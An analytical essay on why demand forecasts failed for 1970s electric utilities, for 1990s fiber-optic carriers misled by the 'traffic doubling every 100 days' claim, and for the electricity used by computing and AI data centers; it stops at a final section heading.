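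US electricity sales were 54% higher in 1987 than in 1972, so predictions in 1972 that demand would keep growing were right. Utilities lost money because demand grew more slowly than they had forecast.

The worst failure came in the Pacific Northwest. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power from dams on the Columbia River, began warning in 1966 that the region would soon run out of good places for dams and would need other power plants. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body, the forecasts behind these warnings were circular. Bonneville made forecasts for many small utilities that had no experts of their own, and the utilities reported those figures to a regional committee, which added them up and sent the total back to Bonneville. GAO found that Bonneville then defended the regional forecast and used it to support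 building more plants.

Utilities used crude forecasting methods. Many extrapolated from the previous two or three years of growth, and some guessed. Most believed power was so cheap that customers wouldn't use less if rates rose. The committee's forecasts turned out to be too high by 600 to 1,600 megawatts a year, the output of half to one and a half nuclear plants.

In 1976 Bonneville formally notified its customers that it might be unable to meet their growing demand by the mid-1980s. Eighty-eight public utilities agreed to pay for nuclear plants 4 and 5, which would be built by the Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of utilities. The consortium sold $2.25 billion of bonds, which would cost about $7.2 billion to repay with interest, according to the Washington Supreme Court's *Chemical Bank* ruling. By early 1982 it had cancelled both plants, and the utilities owed the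 money even though they would never receive the power.

In June 1983 the court ruled that Washington's public utility districts had never had the authority to sign the agreements. The utilities withheld their payments and the consortium defaulted that summer, in what was then the largest municipal bond default in American history (Financial History, 2022). The utilities probably would not have signed without the bad forecast, but the forecast could not have caused the default alone. The cost of the consortium's nuclear program had also risen by about 600%, and the court's ruling moved the loss from the utilities to the bondholders.

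### Forecasters who expected less growth

A few people predicted the slowdown by analyzing demand more carefully. In 1972, the year before the embargo, the economists Duane Chapman, Timothy Tyrrell and Timothy Mount published a forecast in *Science* that included the price elasticity of demand, and they expected growth to slow. They only had to foresee that electricity would stop getting cheaper, not that there would be an embargo. Other early studies supported their approach. Asbury reviewed these studies in *The Econometric Approach to Electricity Supply and Demand* and confirmed with his own analysis that the price elasticity of demand was above one.

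The California Energy Commission reached a similar conclusion by looking at what people used electricity for. Home air conditioning had spread through the Sacramento Valley since the 1960s, and by the late 1970s nearly every household there had it. Few households were left to install it, so the commission expected this source of growth to end and electricity use to grow more slowly. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of long-term American energy forecasts, says the commission was right. California's use of electricity for home cooling hardly changed between 1975 and 1999. The review adds that the reasoning could have failed if people had moved to larger houses or kept them much cooler.

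In 1976 the energy analyst Amory Lovins went further, describing a path on which Americans would get the same heat, light and transport from much less energy. Craig and colleagues compared dozens of forecasts from the 1970s with actual energy use in 2000 and found that almost every one was too high, but they name Lovins's as an exception. His was a scenario of what the country could do if it chose efficiency, so scoring it as a prediction is perhaps unfair. But he took seriously a possibility that most forecasters had left out.

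Even models that included prices could forecast far too much demand. In 1979 the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson used a sophisticated model to forecast energy use in 2000. They assumed oil and electricity prices close to those that actually occurred, but their forecast was still more than 60% too high. Such models would have given the right answer only with assumed prices several times higher than the real ones. They could not represent engineers inventing better motors and refrigerators because energy had become expensive.

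Craig and colleagues also cite Huss, who studied utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982 and found that statistical models using prices and incomes did no better than trend lines combined with judgment. One likely reason is that these models require a price forecast, which can be as hard to make as a demand forecast. In the early 1980s, published forecasts of growth in real electricity prices over the next few years ranged from less than 0.5% to 3.7% a year. With a price elasticity of one, that range alone would make forecasts of demand growth differ by more than three percentage points a year.

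A forecast may be accurate by luck. In 1963 the research group Resources for the Future published a forecast that was almost exactly right about energy use in 1980. The forecast was too low for the 1960s, but a slowdown after 1973, which the group hadn't foreseen, brought actual use back in line with it. By 2000 the forecast was 37% too high.

Craig and colleagues conclude that forecasters between 1950 and 1980 systematically underestimated their own uncertainty. The last official government forecast before the embargo put energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules, but the actual figure was 103. Its lead author cut the forecast to 172 in 1975, which removed less than a third of the error. They also warn that people often make forecasts to sell something. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission projected decades of fast growth in electricity demand and used the forecast to argue for nuclear plants.

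### How utilities changed their methods

Trend lines had worked well enough while prices and growth were steady. According to Nakamura (1983), in *Electric Load Forecasting*, they became inadequate for many purposes once inflation set in during the late 1960s. Utilities added prices and incomes to their equations, and many of them began to build end-use models, which add up demand from individual uses. For air conditioning, such a model might multiply

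number of households × share with air conditioning × electricity used by each air conditioner.

The middle term can't exceed 100%, so the growth the model forecasts has to slow as the market fills up. A trend line has no such limit. In the 1960s, the engineer Chauncey Starr projected that the share of America's energy used to make electricity would keep growing by 2.6% a year and reach 50% by 2000. The actual share was 33%. End-use models also have weaknesses, because they need expensive surveys and miss uses that nobody has invented yet. For electricity in the early 1980s, OTA found that plausible assumptions in such a model gave growth anywhere from 1% to 4% a year.

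No model could narrow that range much, so some utilities began to plan for all of it. GAO's *Analysis of Electric Utility Load Forecasting* describes utilities preparing several forecasts to see how much each assumption mattered, although most still left conservation out. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) recommended decision analysis, in which a planner weighs the cost of building too much against the cost of building too little at each possible level of demand. By 1992 NERC gave an 80% chance that peak demand would grow between 0.7% and 2.9% a year over the next decade. Every growth rate it had forecast from 1977 to 1982 was above that range.

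Utilities began to influence demand as well as predict it. EPRI Journal (1984) noted that a utility short of capacity might do better to encourage conservation than to build new plants, and could offer customers cheap loans for efficient equipment or lower rates at night. This grew into integrated resource planning, in which a utility compares the cost of a new plant with the cost of helping its customers use less, and chooses the cheaper option.

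Utilities also responded by relying less on distant forecasts. According to *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (Hudson, 1993), by the early 1990s they were building few new coal plants and counted on adding gas-fired ones as demand appeared, whether it grew 1.5% or 3% a year. A gas plant burns more expensive fuel, but a utility can build one quickly, so it doesn't have to forecast demand ten years ahead.

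## Why did telecom carriers lay too much fiber in the 1990s?

Like electric utilities, the companies that built fiber-optic networks had to spend most of their money before they knew how much they could sell. Around 2000, an 18,000-mile network cost about $3 billion, and more than 70% of that went to digging the trench and laying the cable, according to *Level (3) Communications in 2001*, a Harvard Business School case study (Silverman and Huntsberger, 2001). Extra strands added little to the cost, while digging a second trench would have been very expensive, so carriers laid far more fiber than they needed at first. They left the spare strands "dark", meaning without the lasers and amplifiers that send light through them.

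How much of this fiber the carriers would need depended on Internet traffic. In the late 1990s most of the industry believed that traffic was doubling every three or four months, but it was doubling about once a year.

### "Doubling every 100 days"

The belief had been true for two years. Until the end of 1994 the US government's National Science Foundation funded the Internet's American backbone, the long-distance links that join smaller networks, and kept good records of its traffic. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, combined those records with their own estimates for later years:

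| December | Terabytes a month | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 2-fold |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.2-fold |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9-fold |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2-fold |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 92-fold in two years |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 1.7- to 2.7-fold |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | about 2-fold |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | about 2-fold |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | about 2-fold |

In 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought the public online, internet traffic doubled about every 112 days. Growth then returned to its earlier rate, but the carriers still based their forecasts on the faster one. The utilities of the 1970s had also extended a trend that didn't last, though theirs broke after they made their forecasts.

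The claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days came from UUNet, a large backbone operator owned by the phone company WorldCom. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, published by the U.S. Department of Commerce in April 1998, attributes the estimate to UUNet in one passage but states it as fact in the introduction. A message on a network operators' mailing list traces the estimate through a white paper from the software company Inktomi to Mike O'Dell of UUNet.

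When O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore talked about growth, they usually meant the capacity of UUNet's own network, according to Odlyzko (2010). Sidgmore said fairly openly that the rest of the industry was growing more slowly, but the press and the public took the two men to mean traffic on the whole Internet. Even experts confused capacity with traffic. At a 1998 conference, the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic growth, and Sidgmore answered with capacity growth, apparently without either man noticing. By the end of 2000, O'Dell himself was writing that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold.

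Even the claim about capacity is hard to believe over a longer period. In early 2001 UUNet advertised enough high-speed line to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. If its network had grown eightfold a year since the end of 1994, it would have started with about one mile of such line. (Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, makes the same argument and gets an eighth of a mile, because he counts seven years of growth instead of six.)

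Companies used the claim to justify building. Level 3, a carrier founded in 1997, spent more than $10 billion on construction. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, Level 3's chief executive, James Crowe, said at a meeting with financial analysts about the third quarter of 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He took this as proof that Americans would soon need more capacity than all the country's fiber could provide.

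### What the traffic data showed

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, checked the claim with arithmetic that anyone in the industry could have done. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold a year, so six years of such growth would have multiplied it by 16⁶, or almost 17 million. The backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, so by the end of 2000 it would have carried roughly 240 million terabytes a month. Even with 500 million Internet users, a generous estimate of the worldwide total, each user would have averaged 1.5 million bits per second around the clock.

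That was enough for reasonably good video, but most users' modems could send at most 28,000 bits per second. Users were typically online for less than an hour a day and averaged about 5,000 bits per second while connected, or about 200 averaged over the whole day. The 240 million terabytes would also have been roughly 10,000 times Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate of actual traffic.

Odlyzko used data from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, to test whether traffic grew slowly only because links were full, and whether people would use any capacity they got. SWITCH's link to the United States was expensive and often congested. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic toward Switzerland grew 88% a year, or about 20-fold in total, while the link's capacity grew 165% a year, or about 100-fold. The share of the link in use therefore fell by four fifths.

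The link was extremely congested in late 1998, when SWITCH tripled its capacity from 8 to 24 megabits per second. Traffic briefly grew faster, then returned to its usual pace. In 2000 SWITCH raised the capacity from 64 to 310 megabits per second in two steps, and traffic growth hardly changed. Students and researchers presumably didn't pay by the bit, so neither price nor congestion was limiting their use by then, but they still needed time to find new uses for the network.

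Brief peaks in traffic are a poor basis for forecasting annual growth, though they can make demand look insatiable. In May 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled its transatlantic link to 90 megabits per second. A week later it announced that afternoon use had passed 80 megabits per second, which it called evidence of "suppressed demand". The announcement may well have been accurate about the busiest moments of the afternoon, but when Coffman and Odlyzko looked up the daily totals, they found that traffic had risen by less than a third and that average weekday use had fallen from nearly 60% of the link's capacity to about a third.

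The evidence for the United States is weaker than these examples because most Internet providers kept their traffic secret. Coffman and Odlyzko use "doubling" to mean growth of 70% to 150% a year. RHK, a consulting firm, estimated growth of about 200%, but even that is only a tripling each year, far below the eightfold or 16-fold growth that the popular claim implied.

### Why so few people corrected it

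Accurate estimates were available early. In 1998 Coffman and Odlyzko, in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, put traffic growth at about 100% a year and noted that this was lower than the figures people often cited. In 2010 Odlyzko asked industry veterans what they had believed during the boom. According to his summary, people who had joined late or worked for small providers tended to take claims of faster growth seriously, since some had seen their own traffic grow that fast. One remembered a thousandfold rise in two years. Veterans at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that the claims were false, but they didn't say so in public.

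Some people in the industry knew that Internet traffic was growing more slowly than claimed but kept quiet out of loyalty to a small profession. Genuity, a large backbone operator, decided that publishing its real growth might make customers think it was losing market share. Others found the exaggerated claim useful when they asked their bosses for money, because expansion plans drew little scrutiny when the Internet was thought to be growing so fast.

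At the end of 2000, AT&T's Internet division was still telling customers that Internet traffic grew tenfold a year, although AT&T's own researchers had published a figure of twofold. Odlyzko persuaded the division's managers to stop. He expected them to be pleased, because AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold a year, so its market share was rising fast. Many of them seemed disappointed, because the tenfold figure had made AT&T's share appear to be falling, which gave them a good argument for getting more resources from the corporation.

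A shortage also helped sustain the belief in a traffic boom. Several industry veterans recalled that traffic growth slowed in 1997 partly because equipment makers and local phone companies couldn't supply enough capacity. When the equipment arrived in 1997 and 1998, capacity rose sharply, and people who confused capacity with traffic thought the boom was continuing.

In the abstract of a paper he announced in *question about Internet traffic growth rates during the bubble years* (2010), Odlyzko blames gullibility, arguing that business leaders lost the ability to do simple arithmetic. That fits the investors who never did the calculation, but the veterans' accounts suggest that incentives mattered at least as much, since many people who had done it gained nothing by telling anyone.

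### Five hundred times the capacity

Forecasters had earlier underestimated demand. Around 1990, carriers and equipment makers expected traffic to grow about as fast as phone calls, roughly 10% a year. Internet traffic then grew much faster than they had planned for, so cautious forecasts had lost credibility by the time carriers were building the big networks.

The amount of data each strand could carry was also growing quickly. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends several colors of light through one strand at once, and each color, or channel, carries its own stream of data. A carrier can add channels by installing equipment along the route, without digging. Early systems had eight channels, which most engineers around 1995 thought would be enough for the foreseeable future. Systems had 40 channels by 1998 and nearly 160 by the end of 2000. Each channel also got faster, from 622 megabits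 per second in 1996 to 10 gigabits per second in late 1999.

A strand using all 160 channels could therefore carry about 1.6 terabits per second. Silverman and Huntsberger cite an estimate that world demand for bandwidth in 2000 was 5.4 terabits per second. Four strands could have carried that much, and a typical cable had 96. The comparison is a little unfair because the demand was spread over many routes, but it gives an idea of how much capacity a single new cable could add.

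Many companies laid fiber between the same cities. At the end of 1999, eight firms, including Qwest, Global Crossing, Williams and Level 3, had built or planned American networks of 16,000 to 22,000 miles each. The networks totaled more than 147,000 miles, though one of the firms had bought its fiber from Level 3. Each carrier could plausibly expect to fill its network if it won a large share of the market, but not all eight could win one.

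Selling dark fiber to other carriers made the business look better than it was. Some carriers sold it for as much as six times what it had cost to install. In 2000, Global Crossing recovered 18% of the cost of its Asian cable by selling 3% of the cable's fiber. The buyers were also betting on future traffic, so their orders were only as reliable a sign of demand as their own forecasts.

Odlyzko calculates in *What caused the telecom crash* that potential capacity rose about 500-fold from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, while demand rose about fourfold. Carriers increased long-distance fiber miles fivefold, and multiplexing let each strand carry about 100 times as much traffic.

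Fourfold growth seems low if Internet traffic doubled every year, which would make it 16 times as large after four years. But in 1997 the Internet used only a tenth of long-distance bandwidth. The rest carried phone calls and companies' private data lines, which grew much more slowly. Odlyzko's figures for 1997 reproduce his total:

| Use | Size at the end of 1997 | Growth a year | Size after four years |
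|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and similar services | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

If Internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and Crowe would have been right that the fiber was about to run out. Some planners overestimated demand further by applying the Internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network. Even with the Internet's correct growth of 16-fold, this mistake would have produced a forecast four times the actual total.

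### The bet on elastic demand

Level 3 also planned to create demand by cutting its prices by around half every year. It expected each halving to triple the bandwidth customers bought, which implies a price elasticity of log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6, and revenue growth of 50% a year. The company also made a stronger claim, that each 1% cut in price would increase demand by 3%. With an elasticity of 3, halving the price would increase sales eightfold and revenue fourfold. Silverman and Huntsberger report both claims without noting the inconsistency.

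Lanning, O'Donnell and Neuman (1999) gave this idea some academic support in *A Taxonomy of Communications Demand*. They argued that past forecasts had been too low because nobody could foresee new applications. They recommended estimating the elasticity of total demand and using falling prices to work out how much bandwidth people would use, rather than guessing what people would do with it. They put the elasticity for long-distance bandwidth between 1.3 and 1.7.

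The way they reached that range shows how little was known. They had an elasticity of 2.84 for a type of data switch, based on equipment sales, but needed one for the service that customers bought. For phone networks they had both figures, 1.28 for the switch and 1.05 to 1.1 for calls. So they assumed that the two kinds of network had similar cost structures, and shrank the data figure's distance from 1 in the same proportion:

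1 + (2.84 − 1) × 0.05 / 0.28 ≈ 1.33

Using an elasticity of 1.1 for phone calls gives 1.66. The baseline is 1 because a company that maximizes its profit would not sell at a price where demand is inelastic. But when the equipment's elasticity is above 1, this method always gives an answer above 1, so it could not have shown that revenue might fall.

Lanning and colleagues also pointed to electricity, with a price elasticity of 2.2 between 1926 and 1970. They calculated this by comparing electricity use with price alone, which attributes to price the growth that came from higher incomes and new appliances. Most later analysts put the elasticity at 1 or less. Lanning and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that their data stopped just before the energy shortages of the 1970s, and that later data fell on a different line.

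Steven Lanning worked at Bell Labs, part of Lucent, which made optical fiber and equipment. He and three coauthors built a planning model for carriers. *Optimal planning for optical transport networks* (Lanning, Mitra and colleagues, 2000) found that a carrier makes the most money by installing new systems often if demand is highly elastic and technology costs drop steeply. The logic is sound, but the model assumes that demand is highly elastic and that the carrier sets its own price. In the real market, eight carriers with almost identical networks were undercutting each other.

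Prices fell much faster than carriers had planned. A high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography that the Richmond Fed cites. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) reports that prices between major American and European cities had dropped about 70% a year for three years and were at or below cost. Many carriers had planned for yearly declines of 10% or more, but Lightwave's *Bandwidth price collapse* found wholesale capacity selling for 99% less than when they built their networks two or three years earlier.

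The effect on revenue follows from multiplying price by volume:

| Case | Volume after a year | Price after a year | Revenue after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3's stronger claim | 8 times | half | 4 times |
| Level 3's plan | 3 times | half | 1.5 times |
| Traffic doubles, price halves | 2 times | half | unchanged |
| Traffic doubles, price falls 70% | 2 times | 0.3 times | 0.6 times |

The last row comes closest to what happened on the busiest routes, though only roughly, because customers paid for capacity rather than traffic and older contracts kept some prices up. But even a customer like SWITCH, which increased its capacity 165% a year, would have spent 20% less each year if its price had fallen 70% a year. If volume doubles when the price falls 70%, the elasticity appears to be about 0.6. The true response to price was probably weaker, because new users and new websites would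 have added traffic even if prices had not fallen.

Slower price cuts would not have sustained the boom in equipment either. Lanning, O'Donnell and Neuman estimated that the capacity of optical technology doubled every 12 months. Coffman and Odlyzko concluded in 2001 that if traffic doubles each year and each dollar buys equipment that carries twice as much, carriers can handle the growth without spending more each year. Annual doubling was extraordinary growth for a communications service, but it only matched the improvement in technology, and many business plans had counted on huge increases in spending.

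### The crash and the new forecasts

Level 3 lost almost $1.5 billion in 2000 on sales of $1.2 billion and had $7.3 billion of long-term debt. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in early 2002, and WorldCom followed in July after an accounting fraud came to light. As a group, suppliers suffered even more than carriers. Spending on telecom equipment grew 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell 24% in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). JDS Uniphase, which made network components, lost $56 billion in a year. Corning, the largest maker of fiber, idled its plants and laid off 12,000 workers.

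Customers' bandwidth use grew throughout. Odlyzko points out that total revenue from telecom services kept rising, helped by mobile phones, and that even Global Crossing's genuine data revenue was growing. Equipment orders collapsed because carriers already had enough equipment for years of growth.

The size of the glut depends on whether dark fiber counts as supply. According to Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber-optic firms?*, Silverman and Huntsberger put the share of fiber in use in 2000 at less than 7%, and Merrill Lynch put the worldwide share at under 9% in 2001. Carriers objected that only lit fiber should count, because they had laid spare strands on purpose to avoid digging up streets again. Their objection had some merit, since dark fiber can't carry traffic until someone pays for the electronics, and lighting one channel across a national network cost $90 million to $100 million.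 But a new network cost $3 billion, so a carrier with dark fiber could add capacity for much less whenever prices rose, which kept prices from rising far.

The consulting firm TeleChoice denied that there was a general glut. According to eWeek's *Study*, TeleChoice surveyed 22 routes between large American cities and rated 63% of them "at or near capacity". That share matches the 14 routes where networks ran at 70% of capacity, so "near capacity" seems to have meant that 30% was free. TeleChoice also calculated that carriers could use up their dark fiber as early as 2004, according to Channel Futures (2001). *Is Fiber Glut Real?* notes that TeleChoice's top telecom client was Williams Communications, one of the eight network builders. Prices kept falling after TeleChoice's study, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage.

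Once other analysts began revising their forecasts, they did so quickly. At the end of 2000, the industry still largely believed that Internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. By the spring of 2001, analysts expected demand to grow only 60% to 70% that year, and some expected growth to slow to about 50% by 2005. Many explained the change by saying that traffic growth had suddenly slowed, but Coffman and Odlyzko found little sign of a sudden slowdown. Internet traffic at Telstra, Australia's main carrier, had almost exactly doubled every year from 1997 to 2000. Growth had slowed in 1997, and forecasters took about four years to notice, somewhat less than the six years utilities took.

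Coffman and Odlyzko then made a milder version of the same mistake. They proposed that data traffic naturally doubled every year, similar to Moore's law for computer chips, and thought this would probably continue for the rest of the decade. They warned, however, that such a law was fragile because it depended on people's behavior. By 2008 growth had slowed to 50–60% a year. In *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic* (2017), Odlyzko described the growth rate as still in a long decline, despite "huge potential sources of additional demand".

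### Was the glut ever filled?

Even if the fiber was only early and online video later filled it, as defenders of the boom often say, carriers built it many years ahead of demand. Traffic grew enormously, but potential capacity outgrew demand by a factor of about 125 between 1997 and 2001. If nobody had added capacity after that, demand would have taken seven years to catch up with traffic doubling every year, or eleven years with traffic growing 55% a year.

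But traffic can grow a great deal before carriers need to light spare strands. TeleGeography estimated that only 10% of fibers carried traffic and that only 10% of the channels on those fibers were lit, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. Carriers could handle ten times as much traffic by filling the empty channels on strands they already used. That would be enough for more than three years if traffic doubled annually, or about five years if it grew 55% a year. If engineers also made each channel faster, the other strands could stay dark even longer. So the success of online video doesn't show that carriers ever lit most of the fiber from the boom. Odlyzko expected in 2001 that the glut would take a long time to absorb.

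Some of the spare fiber may also have become outdated before anyone needed it. Manufacturers brought out a better kind every 18 to 24 months, and newer fiber was cheaper to operate because it needed fewer amplifiers. Level 3 had planned for this by burying 12 conduits and leaving several empty, so it could blow in new fiber later without digging. The empty conduits might keep their value for decades, but Crowe expected that installing new fiber would eventually be cheaper than running the old.

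When carriers did start using a strand years later, they had to sell its capacity at the new prices. Suppose a carrier expected a strand to bring in $100,000 a year from 2001, but didn't start using it until 2011, when the same capacity sold for 1% of the planned price. The strand would have to carry 100 times as much data as planned to bring in $100,000 a year. At an interest rate of 10%, the first year's income would then be worth about $39,000 to an investor in 2001.

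## How good are forecasts of the electricity that computing will use?

In the spring of 1999, telecom carriers were laying fiber for Internet traffic that they expected to double every three months. Peter Huber and Mark Mills used the same growth claim to forecast how much electricity computers would need. In a *Forbes* article titled "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", they wrote that computing already used about 13% of US electricity and would use half within a decade, a share it never came close to reaching.

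Forecasts of computing's electricity use were too high again in 2007 and too low in the late 2010s, just before the AI boom. Utilities are now planning power plants around new forecasts that they base largely on data center developers' requests for power.

### Half the grid for the Internet

Huber and Mills counted devices and multiplied by the power each one used. In their article, reprinted in full in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999), they estimated that a typical PC with its accessories used 1,000 watts. They cited a survey in which Internet users were online 12 hours a week, and said this came to about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, though the correct figure is 624. After adding servers, routers, phone exchanges and factories, they estimated that the Internet alone used 290 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), 8% of US electricity. Other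 computers and chips brought the total to 13%. They gave no calculation for the step from 13% to half, arguing only that demand for computing was growing faster than efficiency was improving.

Jonathan Koomey, an energy analyst at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), checked the longer report by Mills on which the article drew. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, replaced Mills's assumptions with measurements where they had them. These are the five largest items, in TWh a year:

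| Item | Mills | Koomey's team | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large Internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts each, not 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Several websites share a server |
| PCs in offices | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts each, not 1,000 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | A phone company's figure for power per minute of calls |
| PCs at home | 31 | 5 | 200 watts, for 7 hours a week instead of 12 |

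Mills had assumed that an ordinary mainframe drew almost as much power as Berkeley Lab's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world. He had also used the number of websites as the number of servers. The corrections reduced his total estimate by about a factor of eight.

Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, estimated that all office, phone and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, including the power needed to manufacture it. As a check, he noted that growth in US electricity sales slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year after that, just as the Internet took off. Mills cited a government survey that put computers in commercial buildings at 4% of national electricity in 1995, which is more than Koomey's figure but less than a third of Mills's 13%.

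Most of the forecast's error was in its starting point. The forecast had the share growing 3.8 times, from 13% to half. The same growth from Koomey's 3% would have given about 12%, which would still have been much too high. NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials, quotes an estimate that data centers used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, though this leaves out computers in homes and offices.

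A group with ties to the coal industry published Mills's report, and Koomey had funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran a program promoting efficient computers. Both sides had a stake in the result, but Koomey's team relied much more on measurements. The 8% figure spread anyway. Bryce, writing in *Interactive Week*, found it in reports from investment banks and gas companies, and in a speech by George W. Bush during his presidential campaign.

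Energy companies were then planning many merchant gas plants, which sell power at market prices and have no captive customers to cover their costs. Oil & Gas Journal's *Expert forecasts need for 146000 MW in capacity* cites a count by the investment firm Raymond James of about 160 gigawatts of gas plants announced for 1999 to 2003, or 32 gigawatts a year. The firm estimated that the country needed 24 gigawatts a year if demand grew 3% annually. Summer price spikes and shrinking reserve margins were probably stronger reasons to build than computers were. In 2001 the economy slumped and electricity sales fell, and many of the new plants ran far below capacity. Two large merchant companies, Mirant and NRG Energy, went bankrupt in 2003. Their shareholders and lenders took much of the loss, whereas utility customers had paid for much of the overbuild of the 1970s.

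### Why electricity use stayed flat after 2007

Electricity use by US data centers roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005 (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025, *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*). In 2007 the EPA told Congress that servers and data centers had used about 61 TWh in 2006 and would use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if current trends continued. In 2018 they used only 76 TWh (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026, *AI for AI*). The EPA's baseline was partly a warning, since the agency had also modelled more efficient futures, in some of which use stayed flat or fell.

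Masanet and colleagues estimated in a 2020 *Science* paper that the world's data centers did about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity. The electricity needed per unit of computing therefore fell about 20% a year. This happened because chips improved and companies moved work from servers in their own buildings to large cloud data centers, which keep servers busier and need less power for cooling.

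This history shows why electricity is hard to forecast even for someone who understands computing well:

electricity use = amount of computing × electricity per unit of computing.

From 2010 to 2018 the amount of computing grew about 26% a year and efficiency improved about 25% a year. Electricity use depended on the small difference between these rates. If efficiency had improved only 10% a year, electricity use would have grown 15% a year and tripled. A forecaster who predicted the growth in computing exactly but assumed this slower improvement in efficiency would have overestimated electricity use in 2018 by almost a factor of three.

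Mills (2013) again linked digital growth to coal in *The Cloud Begins with Coal*, which mining and coal-power groups sponsored. US data centers' electricity use then hardly grew for another five years.

### The rise that flat forecasts missed

By 2016 the efficiency gains looked dependable. That year Berkeley Lab projected that US data centers would use about 73 TWh in 2020, barely more than the 70 TWh it estimated for 2014. The projection ended in 2020, before the AI boom, but extending it would have given figures that were far too low. Crosier and colleagues report that use rose from 76 TWh in 2018 to more than 200 in 2025, or about 15% a year. Data centers' share of US electricity rose from 1.9% to 4.8%, though *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) puts the current share at roughly 4.5%.

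Koomey and colleagues explain that in the first years of the boom, companies bought whatever AI equipment they could get, even if it was inefficient. AI developers also used each gain in efficiency to build more capable models rather than to save electricity. Some of the earlier savings probably could not be repeated, since a company can move its half-idle servers to the cloud only once.

The forecasts of 2007 and 2016 were wrong for the same reason, which is that each extended a recent trend that soon ended. The EPA's 2007 baseline assumed that computing would keep growing faster than efficiency, and Berkeley Lab's 2016 projection assumed that the two would continue to grow at the same pace.

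Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's next report, in December 2024, found that data centers' electricity use had tripled in a decade and projected that it would double or triple again by 2028. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures as 176 TWh in 2023 and between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. The top of that range is 1.8 times the bottom, for a date only four years after the report.

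### Counting requests

National studies like Berkeley Lab's start from equipment, but a utility needs a forecast for its own territory, so it starts from the requests it receives. In a report Nvidia paid for, Koomey and colleagues compiled forecasts from 14 utilities and grid operators that cover about three quarters of US generation. From 2009 to 2023 these forecasts were usually above actual generation, which rose slowly. In the 2023 forecasts, expected growth over ten years jumped to 26% for the group and about 75% for Georgia Power.

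Requests to utilities for power are a poor guide to future demand because a developer who wants one data center often asks several utilities and builds where the offer is best. If five utilities each receive a request for the same 500-megawatt project, their forecasts can add up to 2,500 megawatts for a project that needs only 500. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) cites a filing in which public interest groups argue that PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states, has no way to check for such duplicates.

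Filing an extra request usually costs little. A former Texas utility commissioner explained that developers take a place in the queue whenever it costs less than the chance of using it multiplied by its value. If a place would be worth $20 million to a developer who used it, and the chance of using it is 10%, filing makes sense at any fee below $2 million. Utilities have little reason to object, since regulators let them earn a return on what they build. London Economics points out that if a new plant turns out to be unnecessary, other customers will usually pay for most of it.

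Nobody has measured the excess nationally. *Risk of AI-driven, overbuilt infrastructure is real* (Kunkel and Wamsted, 2025) quotes James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, who told investors in 2025 that the queues "may be overstated anywhere from three to five times". A former Google engineering director put the ratio of requests to data centers under construction at five to ten. Burke's figure is an executive's judgment, and Vistra's existing plants would earn more if competitors built fewer new ones. But he also had a reason not to call the queues overstated, because Vistra's investors like to hear that demand is booming.

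The evidence from Georgia is better. In October 2023 Georgia Power forecast 12,135 megawatts of growth tied to data centers. Within 18 months it had removed 5,445 megawatts, or 45%, according to testimony by the staff of the state's utility regulator. The staff also found that developers cancelled data centers more often than other large projects, although Georgia Power had assumed the opposite. Bessasparis and colleagues report that the pipeline shrank by another 6 gigawatts between the second and third quarters of 2025.

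Kunkel and Wamsted work for IEEFA, a research group that favors a move away from fossil fuels. They use the Georgia figures to argue against new gas plants, but the figures come from regulators' staff. The figures show how quickly projects disappeared, but not how many new ones replaced them.

### Checking the forecasts against the supply of chips

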